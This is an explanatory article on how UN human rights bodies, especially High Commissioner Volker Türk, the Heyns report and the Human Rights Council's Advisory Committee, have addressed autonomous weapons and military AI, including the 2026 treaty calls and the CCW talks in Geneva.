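# The UN Human Rights Office on autonomous weapons and military uses of AI

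## Who speaks for human rights at the UN on autonomous weapons?

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, or "the Office") is the human rights department of the UN Secretariat. Volker Türk has led it since 2022. He wants states to agree on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and the latest round of talks ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

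Türk is one of several people and bodies who speak about these weapons under the UN's name. Others include a council of governments, a committee of experts, individual experts with UN titles and the Secretary-General. Their powers differ and they have not all asked for the same thing, but news reports often attribute all their statements to "the UN".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns (2013) defined what he called lethal autonomous robotics in almost the same words, and noted that the US Department of Defense and its critics at Human Rights Watch both accepted the definition. Selecting a target typically means comparing sensor data with a stored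 profile, and the weapon attacks when the two match closely enough.

Diplomats in Geneva use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. These have no commonly agreed definition, according to *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). States still have no legal definition, but on 4 September 2026 their expert group in Geneva adopted by consensus a report that characterizes LAWS for the purpose of these talks. In a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair calls this a "working characterization" that depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for. Türkiye put on record that it read the characterization as descriptive and without effect on later understandings.

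An ordinary armed drone is not autonomous by Heyns's definition. Its crew may sit thousands of kilometres away, but a person looks at the screen and decides to fire, which is what Heyns meant by a human "in the loop". With an autonomous weapon, people set the goals and activate the weapon, and are then out of the loop. Some weapons fall in between, with a supervisor who watches and can override them. Heyns doubted that the override would make much difference, since the machine works in nanoseconds and the supervisor may not be able to see the information behind its choice. He was prepared to treat such weapons as autonomous in practice.

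Software that recommends targets to a human is also not an autonomous weapon. It may sift surveillance data and give an officer a list, but the officer chooses the target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, treats target selection as the core of the definition because it separates autonomous weapons from both these decision-support tools and weapons sent at a target that a human chose beforehand. Under this definition, the software is still a decision-support tool even if an officer approves every suggestion within seconds, though that officer is arguably not choosing much.

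A weapon also does not need AI to be autonomous. UNODA counts mines among the weapons with autonomous functions because a simple trigger sets them off. As Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition, a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares radar signals with a library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives at a radar whose signal matches. People decided beforehand that hostile radars were lawful targets, and the weapon finds the particular one to attack.

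### Who can do what

- The High Commissioner speaks for the Office. He can investigate, report, advise and press governments in public or private. The post rests on a General Assembly resolution of 1993, and its holder works under the Secretary-General's authority.
- The Human Rights Council consists of 47 elected states and adopts resolutions, by vote if need be. The Office services its meetings and has no vote there.
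- The Advisory Committee is the Council's group of independent experts. It writes studies when the Council asks for them, as the Council did on new military technology in resolution 51/22 of 2022.
- Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the Council appoints to follow one theme or country. They are not UN staff, and they reach their own conclusions.
- The Secretary-General, António Guterres, heads the Secretariat. Since 2018 he has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", as UNODA records, and in 2023 he recommended a treaty by 2026.

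None of them can oblige a state to give up a weapon. A treaty can do that for the states that join it, and customary international law binds states more generally. When Guterres addressed this November's conference by video, he could only urge delegates to move towards negotiations (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026).

Council resolutions are only recommendations to governments, but the Office must carry out the work they assign to it. The High Commissioner's report to the General Assembly (United Nations, 2024) lists inquiries that the Office was running on the Council's instructions, along with its support for 60 holders of special rapporteur and similar mandates. That support is administrative and does not make a rapporteur's opinion Office policy. Rapporteurs also decide independently whether to agree with the Secretary-General,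 as Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, did when she joined his call for a global prohibition in 2023.

### The weapons treaty in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty adopted in 1980 and in force since 2 December 1983, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). Its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A binding CCW rule on autonomous weapons would therefore normally mean a new protocol, and the treaty's 128 parties can open negotiations on one at their five-yearly Review Conference. The usual precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity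 to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* cites because it came before those lasers were in wide use. A Group of Governmental Experts does the preparatory work. Despite its name, its members are the treaty's parties, though other states, international organizations, academics and campaigners may attend, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. The group works by consensus, so one government can hold up a text. Days after the September 2026 report, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye accepted the same report but insisted that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

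### One machine under two bodies of law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and to take feasible precautions. International human rights law governs how states must treat people in both peace and war, and it includes the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life. Heyns stressed that states may not suspend this right even in an emergency. During a war, lawyers mostly look to humanitarian law to decide which killings are arbitrary.

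Suppose an operator has a small armed quadcopter with a camera. The operator draws a box on a map and loads a target profile, such as an adult carrying a rifle. The quadcopter searches that area and attacks anyone who fits the profile.

On a battlefield, the box covers an enemy trench. A fighter there is a lawful target because he is a fighter, even if he is not threatening anyone at that moment, and the attackers do not normally have to try to capture him first. But they must know that he is a fighter, that he is not surrendering or incapacitated by wounds, and that the blast will not do excessive harm to civilians. Heyns thought a machine might sometimes meet these requirements, for instance if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield. He expected failures when it had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes.

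Sari also argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object under attack, but the operator has only a target profile when activating the weapon, so the machine must do some of the checking. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects this. It holds that people must make the legal judgments before activation and cannot delegate them, which is why it demands tight limits on where and for how long such weapons operate. Sari replies that this view, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not maintain. The objection has some weight, though a weapon confined to a small area for a few minutes leaves the machine much less to decide.

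Now the police launch the same quadcopter over a housing block to look for an armed robbery suspect. There is no armed conflict, so humanitarian law does not apply, and being a suspect does not make the man a lawful target. According to a Human Rights Watch submission to the Secretary-General, human rights law allows the police to use force only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Roughly, they may use lethal force only if he is about to kill or gravely injure someone and they cannot stop him by milder means, such as talking him down, waiting him out or arresting him. Proportionality also means something different here than in humanitarian law, because the police weigh the force against the danger that the man himself poses.

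The rifle profile doesn't settle any of this, because a man who walks out holding his rifle by the barrel to hand it over may still fit it. An officer could shout to him or bargain with him, and Human Rights Watch adds that people would be less likely to surrender to a machine. Killing him because he matched the profile would be arbitrary, though the same match might justify a strike on the trench. Better cameras would help more with the trench than with the suspect, because whether the police may use lethal force depends on what he does next and what else they could try.

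The CCW talks are about armed conflict, so a police quadcopter is largely outside them. The draft characterization in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opened with a bracketed phrase limiting it to the treaty's scope. Human rights bodies can also address weapons used outside armed conflict.

### The Heyns report of 2013

The subject reached the UN through its human rights work. Heyns, a South African law professor, was special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, and he presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. UNODA credits him with being the first to raise the alarm, though Heyns noted that his predecessor had examined the technology in 2010 and asked for an expert group. The 2013 session was still the first time states discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report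 on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* reports that twenty states spoke, including the United States, Russia and China.

Heyns conceded to supporters of autonomous weapons that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge, do not rape, and can let an enemy shoot first. He also took seriously the argument that states might have a duty to use robots if they came to obey humanitarian law better than soldiers do.

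He weighed this against the risk that governments would go to war more readily. A government that risks none of its own soldiers faces less resistance at home, so even if each conflict killed fewer people, there might be more conflicts and more deaths overall. He wrote that where the public would not support a ground invasion, the real alternative to sending machines may be to use no force at all. He also worried that governments might use these weapons at home against demonstrators or political opponents.

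Heyns also asked who would answer for an unlawful killing. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it in advance and did nothing. Heyns wondered whether commanders would understand the programming well enough for that rule to work. Suing the manufacturer would put the burden on victims, who would often be abroad and without money. He argued that using the weapon is unethical and unlawful if no one can be held responsible. He also suggested solutions, such as assigning responsibility in advance and reviewing recordings of every lethal use.

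All of these objections could weaken as the technology and the law improve, but Heyns's last objection would not. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters, even if they complied with the law and saved lives on average. If it is, he held, no level of technical performance can make up for it. Someone who judges weapons by the number of lives lost will not accept that, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

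His recommendations were more cautious than this reasoning might suggest. He asked the Council to call for national moratoria on activities including testing, producing, acquiring and using the weapons until states had agreed an international framework. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, was already asking for a ban. He also proposed that the High Commissioner convene a high-level panel to report within a year.

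That second request shows that the report was Heyns's own. He wrote as an independent expert and addressed the High Commissioner as someone outside his mandate. Human Rights Watch's press release *US Take Lead Against Lethal Robotic Weapons* (2013) nevertheless called him the rapporteur "for the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights" and his text "the UN report". The mistake is easy to make because the Office carried his press releases on its website. But presenting or receiving his conclusions did not mean that the Office or the Council had adopted them.

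The discussion then moved to the weapons treaty, the CCW, whose parties agreed in November 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* places this decision "following" the Heyns report. The experts met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and Heyns addressed the CCW experts two years later. Human Rights Watch quotes him as telling them that to let machines determine when and where to use force against people "is to reduce those humans to objects".

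## What does the High Commissioner want banned, and why?

On 13 November 2026 Türk asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that their users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control. His earlier demands that year were less specific. In June he asked for human control without mentioning a ban, and in September he wanted to ban any weapon that can kill without human involvement.

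### Earlier warnings about AI

Michelle Bachelet, Türk's predecessor, called in September 2021 for a moratorium on AI systems that threaten human rights until there were enough safeguards. According to JURIST's *UN rights chief calls for safeguards on artificial intelligence* (2021), the Office accompanied her call with a report on privacy and other rights, including health, education and freedom of movement. Her stated concern was the lack of accountability for how data is used, though her moratorium, taken literally, might cover an AI-guided weapon.

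Türk's warning of 18 February 2023 was just as general. He said that recent advances in AI gravely threatened human rights, and he asked for safeguards. Dawn's *AI poses ‘serious risk’ for human rights, says UN* (2023) connected the warning to fears of "slaughterbots" and to a call that week by more than 60 states to regulate AI in defence, though the warning itself was about AI as a whole.

### June 2026: human control, and the drones in Sudan

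In his update to the Human Rights Council on 15 June 2026, Türk said that the UN had warned against lethal autonomous weapons for many years and that "this reality is now upon us". He asked states to agree on a common approach that protects civilians, and to "update legal frameworks to require human control and ensure accountability". A treaty would satisfy the demand for updated legal frameworks, but new national laws might too. Both quotations come from *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk Global Update*, published by UNOG Newsroom, the UN's press service in Geneva.

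Most of the passage was about drones. Türk told the Council that, by his Office's count, drone strikes had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May 2026. AFP included the figure in a story about autonomous weapons, *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*, carried by Space War.

The count is strong evidence that drones have become a major danger to civilians in Sudan, where Türk said they had also destroyed aid convoys and energy infrastructure. But it doesn't distinguish between drones that chose their own targets and drones whose targets a person chose, so it isn't evidence about autonomy. A pilot may have watched a screen and fired, or someone may have entered coordinates before launch for the drone to reach unaided, which is enough to hit a power station. To blame autonomy for any of these deaths, investigators would need to know how the drone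 found its target, perhaps from wreckage or mission records. A ban on autonomous weapons would still let armies use drones whose targets a person chooses, subject to the law of armed conflict.

Some of the press missed the distinction. Eastleigh Voice's *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones* reported that Türk wanted a treaty on drones, like those on chemical weapons and cluster bombs.

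Software that recommends targets to an officer raises a different problem, and it may have played a part in one case Türk mentioned in the speech. He again asked for the findings of the US investigation into the attack on a school in Minab, Iran, to be made public, according to the transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 62* (2026). Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials partly blamed over-reliance on AI for the attack. Türk did not mention AI when he spoke of the school, and he asked for disclosure rather than a rule on such software.

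### September 2026: a broader prohibition

Türk went further when he opened the Council's next session on 7 September. He said he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and added that Ukraine had reportedly field-tested such weapons too. He then joined calls for the "urgent prohibition of weapons that can take lives without human involvement", according to the transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 63* (2026).

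These reports of three deaths are about autonomy, unlike the much larger count from Sudan. Türk presented them as reports, not as findings by his Office. In late August, Jamey Keaten of the Associated Press had written that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

In the same speech, Türk also spoke at length about AI in general, asking for "red lines", independent verification and guarantees of safety. He addressed those demands to AI companies and the countries that host them, so they are not part of his position on weapons.

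On 23 September the Office co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC and two other organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists Türk among the speakers but does not quote him. Several of the people it does quote wanted the November Review Conference to start negotiations.

### The two prohibitions of November 2026

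In a press release on Friday 13 November, three days before the conference opened, Türk urged states to agree on a treaty quickly and said that no machine should ever be able to decide "whether a human being survives or dies". Global Issues reports that he wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "either by design or in practice", and weapons whose functions and effects human users could not fully understand, predict, explain and control.

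The ban on targeting people would cover the quadcopter from the previous section, which attacks anyone who looks like an adult with a rifle. It would apply over both the trench and the housing block, even though the fighter in the trench is a lawful target. A soldier could still shoot him or steer a drone at him, but letting a machine select him as a target would become unlawful. Covering the police case would also require a treaty that applies outside armed conflict, which a protocol to the CCW might not do.

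"In practice" is harder to interpret. Presumably it should stop a government from buying a weapon labelled "anti-vehicle" and then using it to hunt people. But an autonomous weapon that seeks out tanks will also kill their crews. If that counts as targeting people in practice, the ban would also cover most autonomous weapons that attack crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, as well as the radar-hunting Harpy whenever soldiers are operating the radar. Little would remain lawful except weapons that attack uncrewed targets, such as interceptors that shoot down missiles. On a narrower reading, a weapon could attack a tank as a military object despite the crew inside. Türk's words allow either reading, and negotiators would have to choose between them.

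The ban on unpredictable weapons would apply whether or not the target is a person. It would cover a weapon that attacks empty trucks if the people using it could not foresee what it would do. A weapon must meet all four of Türk's conditions, so one that users could predict but not explain would fail. That could exclude a great deal of machine learning. For example, an image-recognition system may find trucks reliably in tests even though nobody can say which features of the picture it relies on. The Harpy's method is much easier to explain because it compares a radar signal with a library.

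The Harpy's crew may be able to predict its effects for ten minutes over a patch of open sea, but not for several hours over a city, where a hostile radar might stand beside a clinic. The same weapon could therefore be lawful in one operation and unlawful in another. The meaning of "fully" also matters, because no gunner can fully predict the effects of an ordinary artillery shell. A workable treaty would have to specify how much uncertainty it allows.

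Neither ban would cover remotely piloted drones. They would also leave target-recommending software alone as long as an officer makes the final choice.

### Does he want to ban all "killer robots"?

The press release's title, as preserved in its web address, includes the phrase "international treaty banning killer robots". The Office's spokesperson, Shabia Mantoo, briefed journalists the same day, and UNOG Newsroom summarised the demand as a treaty "regulating" autonomous weapons. *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler, refers to "binding rules".

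The title is accurate if "killer robot" means a machine that targets people. If the term means every autonomous weapon, the title overstates the demand, because neither prohibition would cover a predictable missile interceptor.

Besides the two bans, Türk asked that people continue to exercise judgement and bear responsibility whenever force is used. This would apply to the weapons he would leave lawful, and arguably to an officer who approves a list of targets without really looking at it. Negotiators would still have to turn this principle into specific rules, such as limits on the area a weapon may search, how long it may operate and what its supervisor must know.

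The September wording was broader than either ban, because a weapon that attacks a crewed radar station can take lives without human involvement after launch, whether or not it "targets people". Türk may have narrowed his position in November, or he may have worded a written release more carefully than one sentence of a half-hour speech. The November text is the better guide to what he would put in a treaty.

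### His reasons

Türk gave several grounds, and they support different parts of the demand.

The High Commissioner said that machines do not understand the value of human life. A person who fires a gun can understand it, but with an autonomous weapon, nobody with that understanding considers the particular person before the weapon kills him. A defender of these weapons would answer that the commander did so when he activated the weapon, but the commander decided about a type of person in an area and may never learn who fitted the description. This argument resembles Heyns's 2013 objection that machines should not decide whom to kill, however well they perform. It supports the ban on targeting people but gives little support to a ban on attacking empty trucks.

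Türk's claim that machines cannot assess context as humans can is easier to test. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a shepherd guarding his animals or a guest firing into the air at a wedding. People use their knowledge of the place and human behaviour to tell these apart, and frightened soldiers often get it wrong. Software may eventually do this better than they do. If this were the only objection, the sensible rule would be a performance standard that a machine could one day meet.

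Legal judgement is a separate difficulty, because a machine could correctly identify what is in a scene and still be unable to determine whether an attack is lawful. For example, it might correctly count four civilians near an enemy vehicle. Whether the expected harm to them is excessive depends on how much destroying the vehicle would contribute to the operation, and there is no common unit for weighing the two. A commander could set a limit in advance, but the vehicle's importance may change while the weapon is in the air. The objection is therefore much stronger against a weapon that searches for hours than against one that strikes within a minute.

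The question of who is responsible is most relevant to the ban on unpredictable weapons. Criminal law usually asks what a person intended or knew. Human Rights Watch argues that it could be difficult to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand, and it links this problem to victims' right to a remedy. Courts could hold users to account more easily if users could foresee and control what their weapons do. Even then, governments might not prosecute, since they often fail to prosecute soldiers for unlawful killings with ordinary weapons.

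His last reason was that the technology is developing rapidly and could soon become widely accessible. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, made a similar point at the New York forum, saying the impact would extend beyond a few technologically advanced states. This is mainly a reason to act soon. Wider access would also limit what a treaty could do, because armed groups don't sign treaties and may be able to build a crude autonomous drone from commercial parts. A treaty could still make it harder for them to get better drones if it stopped states from producing and exporting them.

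### The calls by Guterres and the Red Cross

Guterres asked for a treaty before Türk did. In July 2023 he proposed that states conclude one by 2026, and that October he repeated the deadline in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. They wanted a treaty to "ban and regulate" autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023). UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls* adds that they wanted to prohibit machines capable of taking lives without human involvement. Türk's sentence of September 2026 uses nearly the same words.

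Guterres repeated the demand at a meeting in New York in May 2025, saying international law should prohibit machines with the "power and discretion" to take lives without human control. UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025) called this a "global ban on 'killer robots'", so the Office's 2026 title had a precedent.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously. They asked for specific prohibitions and restrictions, which Keaten noted stopped short of a blanket ban. At the launch in Geneva, Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office said that after more than a decade of expert talks, it was time for the next stage (UN Geneva, 2026).

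The three leaders agree that a machine should not target people. They differ mainly on the weapons that would remain lawful. Guterres and Spoljaric explicitly want restrictions on some of them, whereas Türk named two prohibitions and a general principle of human judgement. A treaty could include all of these proposals. However, the 2026 deadline is out of reach. On 20 November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the Review Conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

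### Is existing law enough?

Russia, the United States and others have opposed new binding instruments, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report in The Irish Times (2026). Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on such policy issues, also counts India and Israel among the key opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

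States broadly accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. It already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, including those too unpredictable for their users to distinguish soldiers from civilians. On this view, Türk's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons largely repeats existing law. His proposed ban on targeting people would go further and prohibit attacks that would otherwise be lawful.

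Such a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that at the Geneva talks in 2021 the United States said autonomous weapons might hit targets more precisely than humans. If such a weapon killed half as many civilians as the soldiers it replaced, banning it on principle would result in twice as many civilian deaths as allowing it. A ban could also put an army at a disadvantage against an opponent that kept these weapons, because a drone that selects its own target can continue when the enemy jams its radio link. Reuters mentions that European states have recently left the treaty banning landmines because of Russian threats, so this is a practical worry for governments that otherwise favour arms control.

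The claim that existing law is enough is weakest where lawyers disagree about what that law requires. The ICRC and Sari accept the same treaties but disagree on whether a machine may do part of the work of verifying a target (see the previous section). A new treaty could settle the question. Its opponents could reply that military manuals or an agreed interpretation would also settle it, but neither would bind states as firmly.

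Human Rights Watch also objects that humanitarian law is only part of the existing law. It argues that building AI-based weapons would likely require mass surveillance, which would violate the right to privacy. The privacy objection seems weaker than the one about responsibility, since a developer could train a system to recognise tanks without collecting data on the public.

Hitting a target accurately is different from choosing the right one. A guided missile can strike within a metre of a point that a person selected, and neither of Türk's bans would prevent that. The precision argument is strongest when no person can choose the target, because the link is jammed or there is too little time. In those cases, a ban on targeting people would create a real military disadvantage, and it could lead to more human harm if the alternative were heavier shelling.

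Supporters of a treaty also point to earlier weapons treaties. Türk told the Council in June that the landmine convention had helped reduce casualties from mines by over 75% between 1999 and the early 2020s. In an August paper, the ICRC (2026) also cites the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cluster munitions, and warns that the risks of autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed them widely. But the recent departures from the landmine convention show that governments may abandon such a commitment when they feel threatened.

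## What did Human Rights Council resolution 51/22 set in motion?

In resolution 51/22 of 7 October 2022, the Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to study how new military technologies affect human rights. The Committee's study is dated 14 July 2025 (A/HRC/60/63; in Arabic, *آثار التكنولوجيات الجديدة والناشئة في المجال العسكري على حقوق الإنسان*). The resolution does not call for a ban on any weapon, but the Committee asked states not to develop or deploy autonomous weapons unless people keep meaningful control over them.

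### The text and its sponsors

Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay sponsored the draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022). None of them was a Council member at the time, so they could propose the text but not vote on it. Seven more states joined them before the Council adopted it by consensus. The UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 42nd meeting* (2022) does not name the seven.

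The UN Human Rights Council's *Repercusiones en los derechos humanos de las tecnologías nuevas y emergentes* (2022), the Spanish text of the adopted resolution, has only three operative paragraphs, which are the ones that decide or request something. In them the Council requests the study, tells the Committee to consult governments, UN bodies, companies, academics and campaigners, and decides to keep considering the matter.

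The rest of the resolution is its preamble, which gives the Council's reasons. In it, the Council recognises that military technologies can in some circumstances cause or facilitate violations, that unrepresentative data can reproduce discrimination, and that armed groups may acquire the technology. The Council asks little of states. It encourages them and companies to apply the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, and recalls states' duty to promote accountability and the rule of law. The resolution does not mention autonomous weapons by name.

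The sponsors had wanted stronger wording. Their draft of 30 September stressed "the importance of human decision-making over the use of force" and named "certain forms of automated decision-making" as a possible cause of violations. The final text, a week later, dropped both phrases. It says only that a human must remain central when force is used, and that some military technologies rely on data sets, algorithms and machine learning. The sponsors also cut a passage aimed directly at the makers and sellers of military technology.

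All these cuts are in three paragraphs that Russia had tried to amend. Russia, an observer without a vote, withdrew its amendments once the sponsors agreed to take its concerns into account, but still distanced itself from the consensus. Russia was probably not the only cause of the changes, since India and the United Kingdom also had doubts about discussing human control in the Council. Mexico would have preferred to keep a reference to meaningful human control, and Pakistan said it deeply regretted that some delegations opposed the concept.

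The lost words might have mattered, because an officer who draws a box on a map and leaves a quadcopter to choose whom to attack is arguably still "central", but it would be harder to say that he decided on each use of force. The United States delegate agreed with the weaker sentence that the human element was central, but saw this as a matter of warfare rather than a legal requirement.

### Was the Council the right place?

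Russia argued that the subject was disarmament and belonged in the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body, or under the CCW. India and Poland also thought the Council was the wrong forum and pointed to the Group of Governmental Experts. The United Kingdom said the text went beyond the Council's mandate. The United States and France were more worried about duplication. France announced that it would abstain, but the Council adopted the resolution without a vote.

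Speaking for the sponsors, Panama replied that disarmament forums already discussed humanitarian law widely, while the Council was responsible for all human rights. Paraguay added that the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, had expressed concern about autonomous weapons in 2018.

The Geneva experts discuss armed conflict, and the Advisory Committee later found human rights still largely absent from their talks, which weakens the objection that the study would duplicate their work. The UK had a stronger objection, that the text seemed to cover war and peacetime together, although humanitarian law properly regulates the conduct of hostilities. A study that mixed the two could apply rules written for police to soldiers. But a study that excluded peacetime would have left out the cases that the Geneva experts do not discuss.

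### How the Committee made the study

Fourteen of the Committee's 18 experts formed the drafting group, with Buhm-Suk Baek of South Korea as chair and Javier Palummo of Uruguay as rapporteur. The group invited outside specialists, including Erica Harper, who spoke about the risks of applying military technologies across different fields, according to the Geneva Academy's *Our Expert Inputs UN Discussion on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies* (2023). The Committee also sent a questionnaire and received 22 replies.

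Few governments seem to have taken much interest. India was the only state to speak when the Committee discussed the replies in February 2024, according to the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-first session* (2024). A revised draft followed a year later. *HRC’s “think tank” holds its 33rd session from 17 to 21 February* (Raja, 2025) quotes the draft's finding that critical gaps remained in human rights protection, and the final study kept that finding.

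National human rights institutions, which monitor rights within their own countries, made the boldest proposal, a new special rapporteur on military technologies. The Australian and Danish institutions wrote a joint submission for a network covering 24 countries, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Military Technologies and Human Rights* (2023). A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful, but it provides no way to hold them to account for the quality of those reviews. The NHRI Digital Rights Alliance's *Protecting human rights from military technologies* therefore asked for a rapporteur, independent of states, to investigate and report.

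The Committee did not take up the idea. It recommended instead that states share their legal reviews and that independent bodies, such as the national institutions themselves, lead assessments of a technology's effects on human rights. A rapporteur could have compared countries and published criticism more easily than any national institution can, but would have had no power to force a defence ministry to open its files.

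Privacy International's *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies* focused on the blurred line between military and civilian technology and the responsibilities of the companies involved, with examples from the campaign group's work on facial recognition. The Committee agreed with the general point and thought it difficult to find a new military technology without some civilian connection. The overlap makes regulation harder, because a rule that applies only to weapons would not cover a face-recognition system that a company sells first to shops and later to an army.

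### Beyond weapons

The Committee defines "military domain" as the environment in which armed forces operate and activities related to defence, including security forces. This lets it discuss policing and borders, and it notes growing interest in using autonomous weapons in both areas. Cases such as a police quadcopter over a housing block therefore fall within its discussion.

Many of the technologies it covers are not weapons at all:

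- Drugs, implants and links between brain and computer could make soldiers more alert or faster to decide. A soldier under orders may not be free to refuse them, and interrogators could use such devices to inflict mental suffering without touching anyone. The Committee wants a specific ban on coercive use.
- Facial recognition at borders and in policing is prone to misidentify Indigenous people and people of African descent, especially women.
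- "Cognitive warfare" means influencing what an enemy thinks, including through disinformation produced with AI. Civilians are increasingly among the targets.
- AI could help someone design a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans these weapons whatever technology goes into them, but an attack that resembles a natural outbreak would be difficult to trace.
- In nuclear command systems, AI currently seems to serve mainly for early warning, intelligence and decision support. It could mistake harmless activity for an attack, or leave leaders too little time to check.
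- Lasers and microwave weapons can burn and blind. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers leaves other uses of directed energy outside its ban.

The rights at risk include life, bodily integrity, privacy, free expression, health and access to a remedy. The Committee also includes the right to a clean environment, because military AI uses a lot of energy and depends on materials such as nickel, cobalt and graphite. This environmental concern would be unlikely to come up in disarmament talks.

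India complained in 2022 that the topic was too broad, and the study partly supports this complaint. It gives cognitive warfare and directed-energy weapons three paragraphs each, which is enough to list the dangers but not to work out rules for them.

### AI that helps choose targets

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee is also worried about software that only recommends targets. AI can search large amounts of data faster than people, which makes it attractive under pressure, but it may classify people by crude patterns and, for example, mistake a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon. The Committee fears that reducing people to data removes moral judgement from the decision to use force.

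A human check may not catch the error. In its passage on nuclear command, the Committee describes automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine even when it contradicts their own intuition or training. An officer reviewing a list of suggested targets could make the same mistake, particularly if the software cannot show why it chose them. If people are then killed unlawfully, the lack of transparency could make it difficult to establish individual criminal responsibility or state responsibility.

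Research on explainable AI, which tries to make a system's reasoning visible, may help. The Committee sees progress in this research but warns that more transparency can also expose private data and weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The same trade-off would affect Türk's later demand that users be able to explain what an autonomous weapon does.

The Committee considers whether international law requires human oversight of targeting, and how much, to be a central challenge, but it does not resolve the question. Its passages on targeting do not examine any actual strike. In 2022 the United States had asked for a fact-based study, saying it knew of no evidence for the resolution's concerns about bias and violations, and pointing out that precision-guided weapons had reduced the risk to civilians. The Committee accepts that new technologies can improve speed and accuracy. Its counterarguments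 are mostly legal reasoning and descriptions of possible errors, which are plausible but do not show how often such errors occur. Outside experts would have struggled to find out, because armies seldom publish what their software recommended.

When a soldier unlawfully shoots a civilian, international law treats the shot as an act of the soldier's state. In its study, the Committee also asks whether this still works when an autonomous weapon does something no person could predict, since the rules assume that a human being acted. The problem seems more manageable for states than for individual soldiers, because a government that deploys the weapon has made a choice. A draft text in the Geneva talks would have attributed the use of such systems by a state's forces to that state.

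### What the Committee recommends

The Committee found no international human rights standards that specify what existing law requires of states and armed groups in this field. It also found little national regulation and no international oversight of how states develop, buy and use the technology.

The Committee's firmest recommendation is on autonomous weapons. It says states must not develop or deploy them unless they operate under meaningful human control, and that clear, binding rules should secure this. It leaves open whether the rules should come from a treaty or from national law. Türk would forbid autonomous weapons from targeting people even if their users had them well under control, whereas the Committee's wording could allow that. How much control is "meaningful" remains unclear, and the Committee notes that the Geneva experts had not agreed on an answer.

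This recommendation does not cover software that only suggests targets, but the study's more general recommendations do. The Committee wants states to assess the risks and human rights effects of every new military technology, with public participation, and to suspend high-risk technologies based on the results. Defence ministries would probably resist public scrutiny of secret targeting software, and the study doesn't explain how to overcome that resistance. The Committee also asks states to consider binding or other measures against technologies with a high risk of misuse or irreparable harm, and to bring human rights law into the Geneva weapons talks.

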